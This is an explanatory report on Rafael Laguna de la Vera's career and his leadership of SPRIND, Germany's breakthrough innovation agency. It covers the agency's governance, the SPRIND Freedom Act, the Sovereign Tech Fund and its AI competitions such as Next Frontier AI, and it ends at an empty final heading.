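# Rafael Laguna de la Vera as founding director of SPRIND, Germany's innovation agency

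## Laguna's career before 2019 and the agency he was asked to build

Rafael Laguna de la Vera, born in Leipzig in 1964, is a software entrepreneur and the founding director of SPRIND, Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation. SPRIND is a limited company (GmbH) based in Leipzig and owned entirely by the federal government. Its task is to find, test and fund breakthrough innovations (*Sprunginnovationen*), which are new technologies, products or services that create or overturn a market and change many people's lives. Common examples are penicillin, the internet and mRNA technology. A cheaper or somewhat better version of an existing product does not count. Laguna took up the post in July 2019, after almost four decades in the software business.

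### Software companies

East Germany allowed Laguna's family to leave for the Federal Republic because his father is Spanish, and they settled in Bleche in the Sauerland region. *Rafael Laguna de la Vera*, a speaker profile from Rise of AI, gives the fullest account of what followed. At 16, which would be about 1980, he founded his first company, Elephant Software. At 21 he programmed a cash-register system for the drinks trade with the company dicomputer. He began a degree in informatics at Dortmund University in 1986 but left after three weeks. At 31, in the mid-1990s, he sold his company Micado, and in 1998 he completed a management programme at Harvard Business School.

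Around the turn of the millennium he moved from founding companies to repairing and selling them, as a technology investor, an adviser to venture capital funds and an interim manager (an executive hired for a limited time, often in a crisis). From 2001 to 2004 he helped rescue SUSE Linux, a Nuremberg company that sold its own version of the free operating system Linux, and sell it to the American software company Novell. The profile does not specify his role in the rescue. From 2003 to 2006 he worked on the relaunch of Bäurer, a maker of business software, until the British Sage Group bought it.

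*Interview Of The Week*, in the online business publication The Innovator, gives the same steps and dates. *Rafael Laguna*, a speaker page from the European Innovation Council, the EU's funding body for new technology, also lists him as founding Elephant Software at sixteen. The first two accounts match almost word for word, so they probably go back to a single CV, and their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

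Laguna co-founded Open-Xchange, the company that matters most for his later work, in 2005 and became its chief executive in January 2008. It makes open-source software for e-mail, office work and DNS, the system that translates website names into the numerical addresses of computers. It has 270 employees, according to Rise of AI.

Open source means that anyone may read, use and change a program's source code, usually without paying for it. A company in this business therefore cannot live by selling copies alone. It normally charges large customers for maintenance and security updates under contract, help with installation and faults, a version that it runs on its own servers, or extra functions under a paid licence. A telephone company with millions of mailboxes could run free mail software without a supplier, but it will often pay to be sure that someone who knows the code will repair it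 when it fails. Laguna had spent years in the open source business before he supported open source with public money.

It is unclear when Laguna left Open-Xchange. Rise of AI describes him as both founding director of SPRIND and chief executive of Open-Xchange, while The Innovator refers to the Open-Xchange job in the past tense. Neither gives a date. Outside his own companies, he is a co-founding partner of CODE University of Applied Sciences.

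### Why Germany wanted the agency

In 2017 the federal government discussed breakthrough innovation with people from business and science in a standing forum called the Innovation Dialogue. The Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI), which advises the government, recommended a new agency in its 2018 report. A December 2024 evaluation of SPRIND by the research institute Fraunhofer ISI, the consultancy Technopolis and the law firm Schalast gives the most detailed summary of the commission's reasoning. The government attached the full evaluation to an answer to parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, *Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen*, 2026).

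The EFI concluded that Germany had excellent science, a broad range of funding programmes and real strength in gradual improvement, but did not habitually turn research results into entirely new businesses. Other countries, above all the United States, were bringing breakthrough innovations to market. People in the field use the term "valley of death" for the stage between a working laboratory result and a product that investors will pay for, when the research grant has run out and the technology is still too risky for private money. Private money was also scarcer in Germany. The evaluators cite venture capital investment in 2017 of 1.1 billion euros in Germany and 63.8 billion in the United States, 58 times as much.

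SPRIND's model was DARPA, founded in 1958 inside the US Defense Department to fund radical technology for national purposes. Unlike DARPA, which works towards set missions, SPRIND accepts ideas from any field. Experts and board members interviewed by the evaluators saw no real alternative to a new organisation, because they thought the funding culture of existing ministries and agencies was unsuited to high risk.

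Laguna's version of the argument goes further back. In an interview for the agency's third anniversary, SPRIND's *CREATING THE FUTURE WE WANT* (2022), he said that Germany was still living largely off the industries it had built in the second half of the 19th century.

Politically the matter moved quickly at first. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats took up breakthrough innovation in their coalition agreement of February 2018, and the cabinet decided to set up the agency on 29 August of that year, as Fraunhofer ISI's *Evaluation of the technical supervision of the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovations* records. The legal founding followed on 16 December 2019. (The AfD parliamentary group gives 10 October 2019 in the questions that the government was answering in 2026. Both evaluation documents have the December date.)

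Laguna was appointed between the two decisions. Two more speaker profiles, 1E9's *Rafael Laguna de la Vera, Director, SPRIND* and Falling Walls' *Rafael Laguna de la Vera*, date the appointment to July 2019, five months before the company legally existed. How he was chosen is less clear. DIGITAL X's *Rafael Laguna* says he "was asked to set up" the agency but not by whom, and the other two profiles don't name the people who selected him either. A year later, in SPRIND's *WELCOME INSIDE*, he described the assignment as turning research results and inventions "into new companies or even industries" that would secure prosperity in Germany and Europe.

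### Who decides at SPRIND

SPRIND has two managing directors. Laguna heads the scientific side, which includes the analysts who examine submitted ideas, the innovation managers who look after projects, and the staff who run the competitions. Berit Dannenberg heads the commercial side, which covers accounting, personnel and financial control.

A supervisory board of three to ten members oversees them. According to the articles of association, as reported by the Deutscher Bundestag, the ministries for research, economic affairs and finance each send one representative. Two members should come from parliament, and up to five more from science, business and other parts of society. The chair, Peter Leibinger, comes from business. In a statement on SPRIND's website, the board said in early 2024 that the agency's strategy should be to seek the highest possible return to the economy as a whole, with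 private returns second.

The federal government, as sole shareholder, stands above the board. In practice the two levels overlap, because some officials sit on the board and also represent their ministries as owner. The evaluators saw this as a possible threat to the agency's independence, but board members called the problem "abstract", and it had led to no actual conflict. When asked in 2026, the government said it had never used its power as owner to override the board. The research ministry also has a power of ministerial supervision (*Fachaufsicht*), which the SPRIND Freedom Act of 2023 limited.

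Laguna therefore has real authority, but he shares it, and very little of what SPRIND has funded can be attributed to him alone. Management agrees its choice of funding topics with the supervisory board and the ministries. A managing director must disclose conflicts of interest and generally needs the shareholder's consent to take a second job. Each of the large investments in the early years required a resolution of the supervisory board and a loan from the federal government.

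### From a submitted idea to a contract

Anyone, whether a university group, a company or a private person, may submit an idea at any time of year. The form on the website asks for a general description and answers to 15 questions. The evaluation in Deutscher Bundestag describes the three levels of review that follow.

- An analyst checks the idea for grounds of exclusion and then for its potential as a breakthrough. The criteria include the likely disruption of a market, economic and social effects, technical and economic risk, competitors, the stage of development and the quality of the team. Where the agency lacks the expertise, it brings in outside reviewers.
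- The innovation managers receive the analyst's recommendation, examine the idea themselves and discuss it with all the analysts in a joint call.
- The final level is a committee of the managing directors and innovation managers, the "Board of Trüffelschwein". The name means truffle pig.

The team behind an idea that passes all three receives a validation contract, which pays for research into whether the idea could become a breakthrough innovation. The contract usually runs for six to nine months. The team may produce a first proof that the technology works, study its costs, or look for uses for a laboratory result. SPRIND does not require the work to succeed, and the team may depart from its plan.

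The ceiling on the money, 221,000 euros in 2024, comes from European procurement law. A public body must invite bids from across the EU for any larger service contract, which would make no sense here because a bidder might win the contract to test someone else's invention.

By autumn 2024 SPRIND had received about 2,100 submissions and awarded 90 validation contracts, or roughly one for every 23 submissions. Interest has grown since, with 686 submissions in 2025.

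Some teams find private investors during the validation, and SPRIND then often sees no need to do more. Others return to ordinary research funding when the contract ends because the validation has raised new scientific questions. Until the end of 2023, SPRIND had only one way to support a project that still needed large sums over several years. It set up a wholly owned research subsidiary, which the federal government financed with loans of up to five years. It founded 14 such companies, and 13 started work. The model had serious defects, and since the Freedom Act SPRIND can also buy shares in existing companies, lend them money that later converts into shares, or give grants. It always buys shares alongside other investors, generally on the same terms as the private lead investor.

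### Challenges and Funken

SPRIND initiates a Challenge by setting a goal. Teams apply, and a jury admits some of them to a paid first stage. After each stage the jury compares the results and drops some teams, and the rest receive money for the next stage. A Funke (German for "spark") works the same way but is smaller and shorter. The first Challenge, for drugs effective against many kinds of virus, began in November 2021. By the end of 2024 SPRIND had started five Challenges and four Funken with 77 teams in all.

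In a Funke on quantum sensors, for example, up to ten teams were to start on 20 September 2026 with as much as 450,000 euros each, according to BIOPRO, which lists funding programmes. After five months, the jury decides which teams go on to a second stage, worth up to 150,000 euros more.

Legally, these payments are contracts under an EU procedure called pre-commercial procurement, which allows a public body to order research towards a product that does not yet exist. SPRIND chose it over the usual research grant because grants come with detailed spending and accounting rules. A Challenge team may spend its money largely as it sees fit, but it receives no more if it has not delivered by the end of the stage. Laguna told The Innovator that the format lets the agency "bet on the race, and not just on one horse", and that selected teams have their money within 14 days of the application deadline.

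He also said there that the intellectual property always stays with the participants, and that SPRIND reserves a free, non-exclusive right to use it for five years but never exercises that right. The government's description in Deutscher Bundestag confirms that the teams own their results, but the terms it gives are less generous to them. SPRIND can demand a free right of use that lasts until the patents or other rights expire, and it gains further rights if a team goes bankrupt or does not bring its results to market.

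### Money and term of office

The first public plan, as 1E9 reports it, was for an agency with an initial life of ten years and about 1 billion euros. The evaluation in Deutscher Bundestag gives these annual budgets, in millions of euros:

| Year | Research ministry | Economics ministry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14.0 | – | 14.0 |
| 2020 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 41.2 |
| 2021 | 49.3 | 7.0 | 56.3 |
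| 2022 | 97.1 | 12.0 | 109.1 |
| 2023 | 147.1 | 22.3 | 169.4 |
| 2024 | 190.2 | 26.3 | 216.5 |

The agency had been allotted a total of about 606 million euros by its fifth anniversary, some 60 percent of the planned billion. The increase went mostly to the subsidiaries and the Challenges. Most of the economics ministry's share for 2024 was for a separate programme, the Sovereign Tech Fund, which supports open-source software. The interior ministry added 8.7 million euros that year. SPRIND had about 80 employees in March 2024, or just over 300 including its subsidiaries.

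Laguna was still in office in the second half of 2026. The May version of SPRIND's *Privacy Notice* (2026) lists him and Dannenberg as the management board, as did the company's legal notice, *OUR CONTACT DETAILS*, in August. The news on SPRIND's homepage up to 22 November 2026 does not announce a successor. Neither these pages nor his published profiles state how long his contract runs.

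## Bureaucracy and innovation culture: the campaign for the SPRIND Freedom Act

### Laguna's diagnosis and remedies

Laguna's main complaint about Germany is that it lives off old industries and rarely founds new ones. In the 2022 interview with SPRIND, he named pharmaceuticals, chemicals and cars as the old industries and said the country had rested on its laurels for about 80 years while others built the important hardware and software companies in the United States and Asia. Dannenberg, his fellow managing director, partly blamed past success, saying German manufacturers had done so well from gradual improvement that the country forgot how to turn research into new products and companies.

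Laguna rejects the idea that the biggest innovations come from the free market alone. He points out that DARPA and NASA paid for new technology before private financiers would take the risk. He objects to how German institutions work and which careers they reward, not to state involvement in innovation.

He explained this in the Börsen-Zeitung's *Germany must prove that it is still capable of disruption*, an interview with the financial newspaper about five years after SPRIND's founding. Science, business and politics, he said, are three systems that have more or less closed themselves off from one another. People make their careers inside one of them, and a professor with civil servant status who leaves to start a company has no "return ticket". (The newspaper also supplies a date missing from his other profiles: he managed Open-Xchange until 2020, so he held both posts for a time.)

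His remedies in that interview were:

- a right of return for academics who leave a university, and a "Founding Index" that would count the companies they have started alongside the citations of their papers
- a large fund for growing technology companies, with money from the state, businesses and investors, because start-ups in Germany find their first money fairly easily but struggle to pay for expansion
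- the investment of some pension savings in technology, with a state guarantee for the pensions themselves
- far more money for SPRIND, which had 220 million euros that year and would need about 1.2 billion to compare with the United States.

The pension proposal is the most open to dispute. Laguna said such a fund would be highly profitable and that experience showed the state never had to pay out on such a guarantee, but he gave no figures for either claim. If he were wrong, taxpayers would bear the loss.

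He had already made the optimistic case in *Sprunginnovation*, a book he wrote with Thomas Ramge in about 2021. MIT Press published it in English as *On the Brink of Utopia*. He summarized it as a book about how science and technology can solve the big questions of our time and create prosperity. He told members of parliament that he wrote it to set down SPRIND's mission, so it is partly publicity for the agency.

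Ralf Lindner, a researcher at Fraunhofer ISI, gave the Bundestag's research committee a more detached account of German innovation on 8 November 2023. The weaknesses he listed, recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 58. Sitzung* (2023), resemble those Laguna describes: companies that keep to established paths, and a risk-averse culture that holds back new business models. The EFI had come to a similar view in 2018. But Lindner also listed very close exchange between science and industry as a strength, while Laguna describes the two as sealed off from each other.

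The two men were probably talking about different things. Raoul Klingner of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, the research organisation to which Lindner's institute belongs, told the committee that companies pay Fraunhofer about 900 million euros a year for contract research. German research therefore does reach German business, and much of it helps existing companies improve what they already make. Klingner also defended this kind of gradual improvement, which mid-sized companies need to stay competitive. Laguna is concerned with people who change systems and found something new.

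### Why the state-owned subsidiary was a poor way to fund a start-up

SPRIND was itself an example of the problem. When the cabinet decided in August 2018 to set up the agency, it promised special freedoms, including a budget that SPRIND could carry over from year to year and salaries that would attract highly qualified people. In his written statement for the 2023 hearing, *Stellungnahme von Rafael Laguna de la Vera* (2023), Laguna described what became of that promise.

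In October 2018 the Federal Court of Audit, which examines government spending, sent parliament's budget committee a critical report on the planned agency. It recommended that companies should in principle repay public funding for research close to application, and it opposed a special fund outside the normal budget. According to Laguna, the ministries applied this advice directly when they designed SPRIND's finances, which led to the wholly owned subsidiary with a repayable loan.

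The auditors had a reasonable case. If taxpayers pay for development close to the market, the company that profits can fairly return the money, and parliament can follow spending more easily in the ordinary budget than in a separate fund. The difficulty lay in how the arrangement worked for a team of inventors:

1. SPRIND's supervisory board approved the project, and SPRIND founded a company that it owned completely.
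2. SPRIND applied to the ministries for a loan, typically 20 to 80 million euros over five years. The federal government and the new subsidiary signed a contract for it under public law.
3. The inventors kept a separate company of their own, which signed a cooperation contract with SPRIND and the subsidiary. Another contract covered the administrative services that SPRIND provided.
4. Any patents and other intellectual property that arose from the joint work went to the subsidiary, as the government confirmed in Deutscher Bundestag.
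5. To bring the technology to market, the parties then had to find a way to move it out of state ownership.

An ordinary start-up raises money by selling shares to investors and attracts good staff by promising them a share of any later success. A SPRIND subsidiary could do neither while the state owned all of it. Investors would not have gained the new patents by buying into the inventors' own company, because the subsidiary owned them. Laguna told the committee that all of SPRIND's large projects had become companies, yet SPRIND had been unable to raise private capital for them.

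The evaluators who examined SPRIND in 2024 agreed that the subsidiaries were rather unsuitable. The model had produced research companies with no commercial activity instead of agile start-ups, which made them harder to sell later. The lack of commercial activity also weakened the auditors' argument for repayment, since a company with no sales has little money to repay a loan unless someone buys its technology. Some inventors had rejected the model after negotiating with SPRIND.

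The evaluators still advised SPRIND to keep using subsidiaries in individual cases, such as research that needs special protection or a project that requires a lot of technical infrastructure. But Laguna told the committee that he wanted to get rid of most of the subsidiaries by converting them to new forms of funding. He expected this to fail in some cases because of how they were set up or because the parties would not agree. At a board meeting in June 2025, members pressed management to prevent further delays in the subsidiaries' annual accounts.

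### What Laguna asked for in November 2023

By his own account, Laguna noticed the gap between the cabinet's promise and the actual rules only after he had agreed to take the job. In January 2020 he went to the research ministry and asked for a return to the original decision. Officials told him he could either spend two or three years getting a change through parliament and do nothing in the meantime, or work with what he had and prove that he could achieve something. He chose to work with what he had.

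The next government promised better conditions for SPRIND in its 2021 coalition agreement and sent the Bundestag a bill in 2023. In the first debate, the research minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, said that nobody can jump with lead on their feet. The bill entrusted SPRIND with a public task by law (*Beleihung*), so that the agency, a company under private law, could choose its own projects and forms of funding. It also allowed SPRIND to buy shares in companies.

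At the hearing Laguna said that he was speaking in his own cause and would make no demands. His written statement nevertheless contained four requests for changes:

| Subject | Government's draft | Laguna's request |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial supervision | The research ministry checks that SPRIND has suitable procedures and works economically | Leave this to the supervisory board |
| Income from repayments and sales | Half goes back into breakthrough innovation | SPRIND keeps all of it |
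| Stakes above 25 percent | The finance ministry must consent. It has three months for stakes under 10 million euros and no deadline for larger ones | One month, whatever the value |
| Pay limits | A partial exemption, restricted to two years for private companies | Clearer wording and a review of the two-year limit |

The last row concerns a rule barring organisations that depend on federal money from paying their staff better than comparable federal employees. Laguna wanted to give the finance ministry one month to respond, the period that already applied to public research institutes, and to count silence as consent.

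When Anna Christmann of the Greens asked which changes mattered most, EFI chair Uwe Cantner named ministerial supervision first and the division of income second. Laguna agreed with that order. He argued that supervision duplicated the work of a well-qualified board, and that auditors already checked the accounts every year. He reminded the committee that the government, as owner, could reverse any board decision or "pull the plug" at any time.

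### Where the other experts differed

The other seven experts all supported SPRIND and welcomed the bill's purpose. Stephan Seiter of the Free Democrats remarked that such agreement was rare in that room. The choice of experts partly explains the agreement. Cantner's commission had recommended the agency, Thomas Oehl's venture capital firm Vsquared hoped to invest alongside it, and Klingner hoped that Fraunhofer would later benefit if SPRIND removed any barriers. Nobody from the Court of Audit was on the panel. Lindner declined to comment on the disputed clauses because his institute had just begun evaluating SPRIND.

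Several experts wanted to go further than the bill. Cantner saw no need for the finance ministry's consent at all, because the budget rule behind it suited public utilities and research institutes better than start-ups. He also objected that SPRIND could carry over only 30 percent of its budget to the next year. Michael Bruno Klein, who represented an association of industrial research organisations, wanted to give Laguna complete freedom for ten years and then assess the results. Other funding bodies would not get similar freedoms in the meantime.

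The investors cared most about speed. Franziska Teubert of the German start-up association said that a three-month wait would shut SPRIND out of almost any deal, but that four weeks was workable. Oehl agreed that four weeks was workable. He also proposed non-voting observer seats on the board, which Laguna welcomed, and a share of profits for SPRIND's staff.

Rainer Kattel of University College London raised the most serious reservation. He favoured a more flexible agency but found too little in the bill about how it would remain accountable. He proposed tying SPRIND to the broad public goals, or "missions", in the government's research strategy and judging it by its contribution to them instead of its profits. Petra Sitte of the Left Party also wanted politicians to keep some influence, particularly over how SPRIND reinvested its income.

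Lindner argued that an agency that works on every subject can spread itself too thin, because its staff need close contact with the researchers and companies in each field. He recommended that SPRIND choose some areas of focus in the medium to long term, as DARPA does, but thought it too early to name them. He was less sure about Kattel's missions, which he understood to depend on technologies already on the market.

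Laguna opposed direct political influence on the subjects SPRIND worked on. He said the agency had to be able to continue a project when political fashions changed, or it would become a *Projektträger*, an organisation that administers funding programmes for a ministry. He added that SPRIND looked at the missions and helped to define some of them. This only partly answers Kattel, because an agency that helps to write its own goals and then decides how far to follow them is not accountable in the sense Kattel meant.

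Laguna believed that In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment fund, had attracted about 23 times its own money in private capital, and said that a factor of 20 after ten years would be a success for SPRIND. Cantner thought it impossible to calculate returns in advance for innovations of this kind, and the supervisory board later ranked private returns second.

### What the Act changed and what it kept

Parliament passed the SPRIND Freedom Act at the end of 2023, giving Laguna most of the instruments he had sought since 2020. Within months, inventors who had refused the subsidiary model told the evaluators that shares and convertible loans suited their companies far better, and some had contacted SPRIND again.

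Parliament kept the 25 percent threshold and the three-month period for the finance ministry's consent. The dispute has mattered less in practice than the hearing suggested. Investors in start-ups seldom take more than a quarter of a company in one funding round, and SPRIND's first stakes were all smaller. The government reported in June 2026 that no SPRIND investment had yet needed the ministry's consent. The rule could still be harmful, since SPRIND might avoid the wait by taking a smaller stake than a project needs. The evaluators raised that possibility but had too little experience with the new instruments to judge it.

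The Act also kept a limited form of ministerial supervision, which should concentrate on whether SPRIND has appropriate procedures and works economically. As a compromise, parliament ordered a separate evaluation of the supervision by 31 January 2026, after which the government would consider changing the law.

### The 2025 evaluation of ministerial supervision

Technopolis and Fraunhofer ISI completed this evaluation in November 2025, and the government published the full text through the Bundestag. The evaluators studied the legal documents, interviewed 19 people, observed the June 2025 board meeting and compared SPRIND with agencies in Sweden, Britain and Switzerland. They asked what control the government would lose if the supervision ended.

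Their answer was almost none. Three ministries and two members of parliament hold half of the ten seats on the supervisory board. The board decides by majority, so the evaluators concluded that the federal side can in effect block any proposal. That assumes both members of parliament vote with the ministries, but in 2023 one of them belonged to the opposition. SPRIND needs the board's approval to commit more than 10 million euros in total to one company's project. As owner, the government can give the managing directors instructions, dismiss them or dissolve SPRIND. It hardly needs to use these powers, because SPRIND's managers know about them and consult the research ministry in advance. The commercial management and the responsible unit in the ministry talk every week.

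The evaluators found that ministerial supervision adds only an easier way to control SPRIND. The responsible unit can act on its own, whereas a proposal in the board needs the support of other members, and an instruction from the owner needs agreement within the ministry and, at the time, with the economics ministry. The evaluators saw this as a danger because the Act's wording is vague, and a stricter official could read it as permission to demand that SPRIND submit every decision beforehand. They recommended removing ministerial supervision from the Act and keeping legal supervision, which checks only whether SPRIND obeys the law. Research ministry officials also told them that they could do without ministerial supervision.

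Others saw the same ease of use as an advantage. Finance ministry officials called the supervision "minimally invasive" because it lets the research ministry ask, without a formal confrontation, about SPRIND's internal organisation, which board meetings leave too little time to discuss. The economics ministry did not share the fear of micromanagement and thought the supervision helped prevent favouritism. One board member explicitly supported it, but most considered it unnecessary or even harmful.

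There is also a constitutional argument for supervision, because German ministers answer to parliament for what their departments do. The usual view is that an unbroken line of responsibility should run from voters through parliament to every public authority. An agency that spends hundreds of millions of euros with little ministerial control strains that principle. The research on public agencies that the evaluators reviewed supports independence only conditionally. Several studies found that it improves performance when an agency has clear goals and suitable ways to measure them. The three foreign agencies have more freedom in their internal affairs, but governments abroad rely more on agreed targets. If Germany drops the supervision without setting clearer targets, it will copy the foreign agencies' freedom without the targets that accompany it.

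The case against ministerial supervision also depends on a board capable of supervising the agency. The evaluators judged that the board was capable, and described the meeting they attended as well prepared and critical. However, some members told them that they struggled with the growing volume of documents, and some wanted more technical expertise on the board. The board was discussing specialist committees as a remedy. The evaluators could not interview the research ministry's board member because the government had just changed.

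When the AfD parliamentary group later asked whether the government would follow the recommendation, the government replied in June 2026 that the research ministry and SPRIND were drafting a paper on "principles of cooperation". It did not say whether it would amend the Act. The chancellor had already decided in May 2025 that the research ministry would exercise the owner's rights alone, without the economics ministry. That removes one of the hurdles to the owner issuing an instruction, and means that a single ministry holds the owner's powers, supervises SPRIND and has a seat on the board.

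## Technological sovereignty, computing and AI: from open-source funding to Next Frontier AI

### Laguna's case for a European effort

Technological sovereignty is a country's or region's ability to develop, run or freely choose key technologies without depending on a few foreign suppliers. Laguna thinks Germany is too small to achieve it alone. In spring 2025 he told The Innovator that no single European country could compete globally, and that countries should pool their resources wherever a technology needs enormous sums or very many skilled people. He gave AI as an example, saying "You cannot have enough AI people."

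He gave that interview in the German embassy in Paris, where SPRIND was seeking closer ties with France. He called joint work on defence innovation a must and said SPRIND was building a military version of itself. He advised other governments to copy the agency outright and hoped the copies would form a European association whose work the European Commission could build on. In June 2026, according to SPRIND, an expert commission considering a French agency for breakthrough innovation recommended close cooperation with the German one.

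Laguna has a fairly loose definition of keeping a technology in Europe. He told The Innovator that SPRIND had succeeded in keeping Marvel Fusion, a German nuclear fusion start-up, although the company was building its test facility at Colorado State University. His reason was that almost all of its latest 113 million dollars in funding had come from Europe, including some from SPRIND. On this view, sovereignty depends more on who owns and finances a company than on where its facilities are.

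His main complaint about AI in the same interview was that only the biggest companies can afford to develop the most powerful models, because training them takes expensive central data centres. This shuts out start-ups and small and medium-sized companies, especially in Germany and the rest of Europe. But he saw good chances of Germany catching up internationally, as Deutschlandfunk's *Experte sieht Chancen für Deutschland, bei der KI international noch aufzuholen* (2026) reported on 27 August. Two days earlier, business representatives had warned the federal cabinet at its retreat in Neuhardenberg that Germany and Europe could fall behind, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Wirtschaft warnt vor Rückständigkeit bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026).

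Johanna Ballesteros, Johann Laux and Nicklas Berild Lundblad of the Oxford Internet Institute distinguish between present and future sovereignty in *Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty* (2026). Present sovereignty means securing technology that already exists, while future sovereignty means building what does not exist yet. SPRIND has tried both, the first through the Sovereign Tech Fund and the second through its competitions on computing and AI.

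### The Sovereign Tech Fund

Almost all modern software contains open-source components that its makers did not write. A banking app, for instance, may use one free library to encrypt messages, another to transfer files and a third to record errors. Thousands of companies use the same component, and all of them would benefit if someone paid to maintain it. But because each can use it without paying, each has a reason to leave the cost to the others. As a result, a component that much of the internet depends on may have only a few maintainers, who work on it in their spare time.

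The danger became widely known in December 2021, when security researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that records what a program is doing. Companies and public authorities around the world had to search their systems for it, and many had not known they were using it. The business model Laguna knew from Open-Xchange does not solve this problem well, because customers will pay for support for a mail system, but hardly anyone buys a support contract for a small library inside another product.

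The Sovereign Tech Fund started work under SPRIND in October 2022 with money from the economics ministry. Adriana Groh and Fiona Krakenbürger, who had previously run a public programme for open-source developers, built and led it, so they deserve more credit for its design than Laguna does. The fund pays maintainers under contract to fix security flaws and old bugs, write documentation and improve the tools other programmers use to build software. It has funded Log4j and curl, a data-transfer program found in phones, cars and servers.

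The fund was an odd fit for an agency devoted to breakthroughs, because maintenance keeps existing software working as it did before. But SPRIND had useful experience in paying small teams quickly under contract. Since late 2024 the fund has been one of several programmes of the Sovereign Tech Agency, a SPRIND subsidiary with its own management. The subsidiary also pays individual maintainers through fellowships and helps projects find and fix security flaws.

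### New computing concepts and Composite Learning

On 29 July 2022, before the current AI boom, SPRIND launched competitions on new computing concepts and long-duration energy storage. Laguna said the agency "focused on many AI topics" in 2024, including detecting and preventing deepfakes (artificial images, sound or video that pass for real) and a method called Composite Learning.

Composite Learning directly addresses his complaint about data centres. Companies normally train a large model on thousands of identical chips in one building. Each chip processes part of the data and calculates how the model's numerical settings should change. The chips then exchange these changes over very fast connections, update the model and start again. The method works badly when the chips are of different types or in different cities, because the fast chips sit idle until the slow ones finish and the network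 delays them all.

Laguna described Composite Learning as a combination of distributed, decentralised and federated learning. In federated learning, each organisation trains a shared model on its own data and passes on only the changes to the model, so hospitals, for example, could improve it without handing over patient records. SPRIND asked the teams to make this work on hardware from several manufacturers, from powerful graphics processors to ordinary ones. They had to deal with incompatible devices, slow connections and the usual reliance on a central server that collects the updates.

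More than 50 teams applied. In February 2025, SPRIND chose seven with the help of a jury, from universities and start-ups in Germany, France and Britain. The first stage was to run until January 2026. Each team had to publish a working core of its software as open source, on which anyone could build commercial services. If the method worked at full scale, a group of mid-sized companies could train a model together on equipment they already owned, without depending on a single cloud provider or chip maker.

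Slow connections remain the main difficulty. Chips in a single hall exchange data far faster than chips joined over the internet, and larger models have more settings to exchange. Composite Learning therefore looks most promising for companies that need a good model of moderate size or must keep their data private, and less so for matching the largest American and Chinese models.

### The plan for Next Frontier AI

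On 3 December 2025, at the EurIPS AI conference in Copenhagen, SPRIND announced a programme of five to seven years to build at least three European frontier AI labs, companies that develop models at or near the best performance in the world. SPRIND's *Leapfrogging our way to European sovereignty in AI* (2025) argues that Europe has excellent researchers but almost no such companies, and will become more dependent on the United States and China if it does not train its own models. The programme's recruitment page, *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*, adds the cultural argument that "Frontier AI encodes values and power" and that a continent relying on other people's models gives up both.

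Next Frontier AI reflects a different idea of sovereignty from Composite Learning. It is meant to produce up to three winners, each able to raise about a billion euros, whereas the earlier competition was meant to let many companies train models together with less equipment.

As managing director, Laguna is responsible for the programme, but others at SPRIND have shaped it and argue for it in public. SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI Launches at EurIPS in Copenhagen* (2026) names Johannes Otterbach and Mirko Holzer as the programme's strategic heads. Otterbach, who advises SPRIND on investments in AI and quantum technology, also co-initiated the competition that forms the programme's first part. Jano Costard runs SPRIND's Challenges.

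That competition, the Next Frontier AI Challenge, is the largest SPRIND has ever launched. It lasts 24 months. Its stages, as SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026) sets them out, are:

| Stage | Teams | Most each team can receive | What a team should show | Jury decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (7 months) | 10 | €3 million | First technical evidence for its idea, such as a report or draft paper | February 2027 |
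| 2 (8 months) | 6 | €8 million | Results that confirm or refute the idea at larger scale, and discoveries that improve relevant measures five to ten times | October 2027 |
| 3 (9 months) | 3 | €15.5 million | A working prototype, applications that users are testing, and long-term access to computing power | July 2028 |

If every place is filled, the stages cost 30, 48 and 46.5 million euros, a total of 124.5 million, advertised as 125 million. A winning team receives 26.5 million over the two years, while one that leaves after the first stage receives 3 million. SPRIND takes no shares in return. If a team fails to bring its results to market, SPRIND can for three years require it to license them to others on fair terms.

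The billion euros for each winner is meant to come from public and private investors, not from the budget. SPRIND has promised to help the winners raise it, and the last stage includes preparing the documents that large investors want.

### The approaches and the teams

SPRIND wants teams to look beyond the current type of model. Most of today's leading language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and developers have improved them largely by using more data, computing power and parameters. The Challenge excludes teams whose main idea is to continue this scaling. It also excludes copies of existing models, slightly leaner versions of them, and models merely adapted to one subject.

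The competition's aim is harder to define, but The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition to build Europe’s first frontier AI* lists examples from the call, including designs that process long sequences without the transformer's attention mechanism, language models that refine a whole passage in repeated steps instead of writing it word by word, systems that combine neural networks with logical rules, and models for designing proteins or materials. Each team had to argue that it could improve at least one essential measure, such as energy use or the amount of training data, at least tenfold.

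This test is demanding but narrow, since a model that needs a tenth of the energy but does far less is not a frontier model. The later stages partly correct for this, because teams must show that their results keep improving as their systems grow, and a jury can tell them to continue, change direction or stop.

Teams from more than 30 countries applied, and ten began work in July 2026. According to SPRIND (2026), three come from Germany, two each from Britain, France and Switzerland, and one from Italy. SPRIND's *Ten teams selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026) names eight of them: After Labs, Aionic Labs, Continuous Intelligence, Feyer, Ontic Labs, Paradigma, UMA and Weight Space Labs. The other two are keeping their identities secret for now. Several founders used to work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Hugging Face, and some of the companies grew out of Oxford, ETH Zurich and the universities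 of Tübingen and St. Gallen.

Their projects fall into a few groups:

- Some teams are working on AI for the physical world. This includes "world models", with which a robot can predict what will happen if it acts in a certain way, and programs that invent industrial hardware.
- Others want a model to read live measurements from machines directly, or to go on learning from each interaction. Today's models mostly stop learning when their training ends.
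- Another project aims to automate scientific discovery.
- One team is training a model on the settings of other neural networks, where most developers would use text or images. It hopes to make language models much more efficient.

Late in 2026 the first stage was still under way, and the jury had not yet made its first selection. SPRIND had opened a parallel competition, Next Frontier Robotics, with up to 90 million euros for as many as 15 teams over 36 months. In September it started a programme to connect established companies with the AI and robotics teams.

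### Whether a smaller effort can succeed

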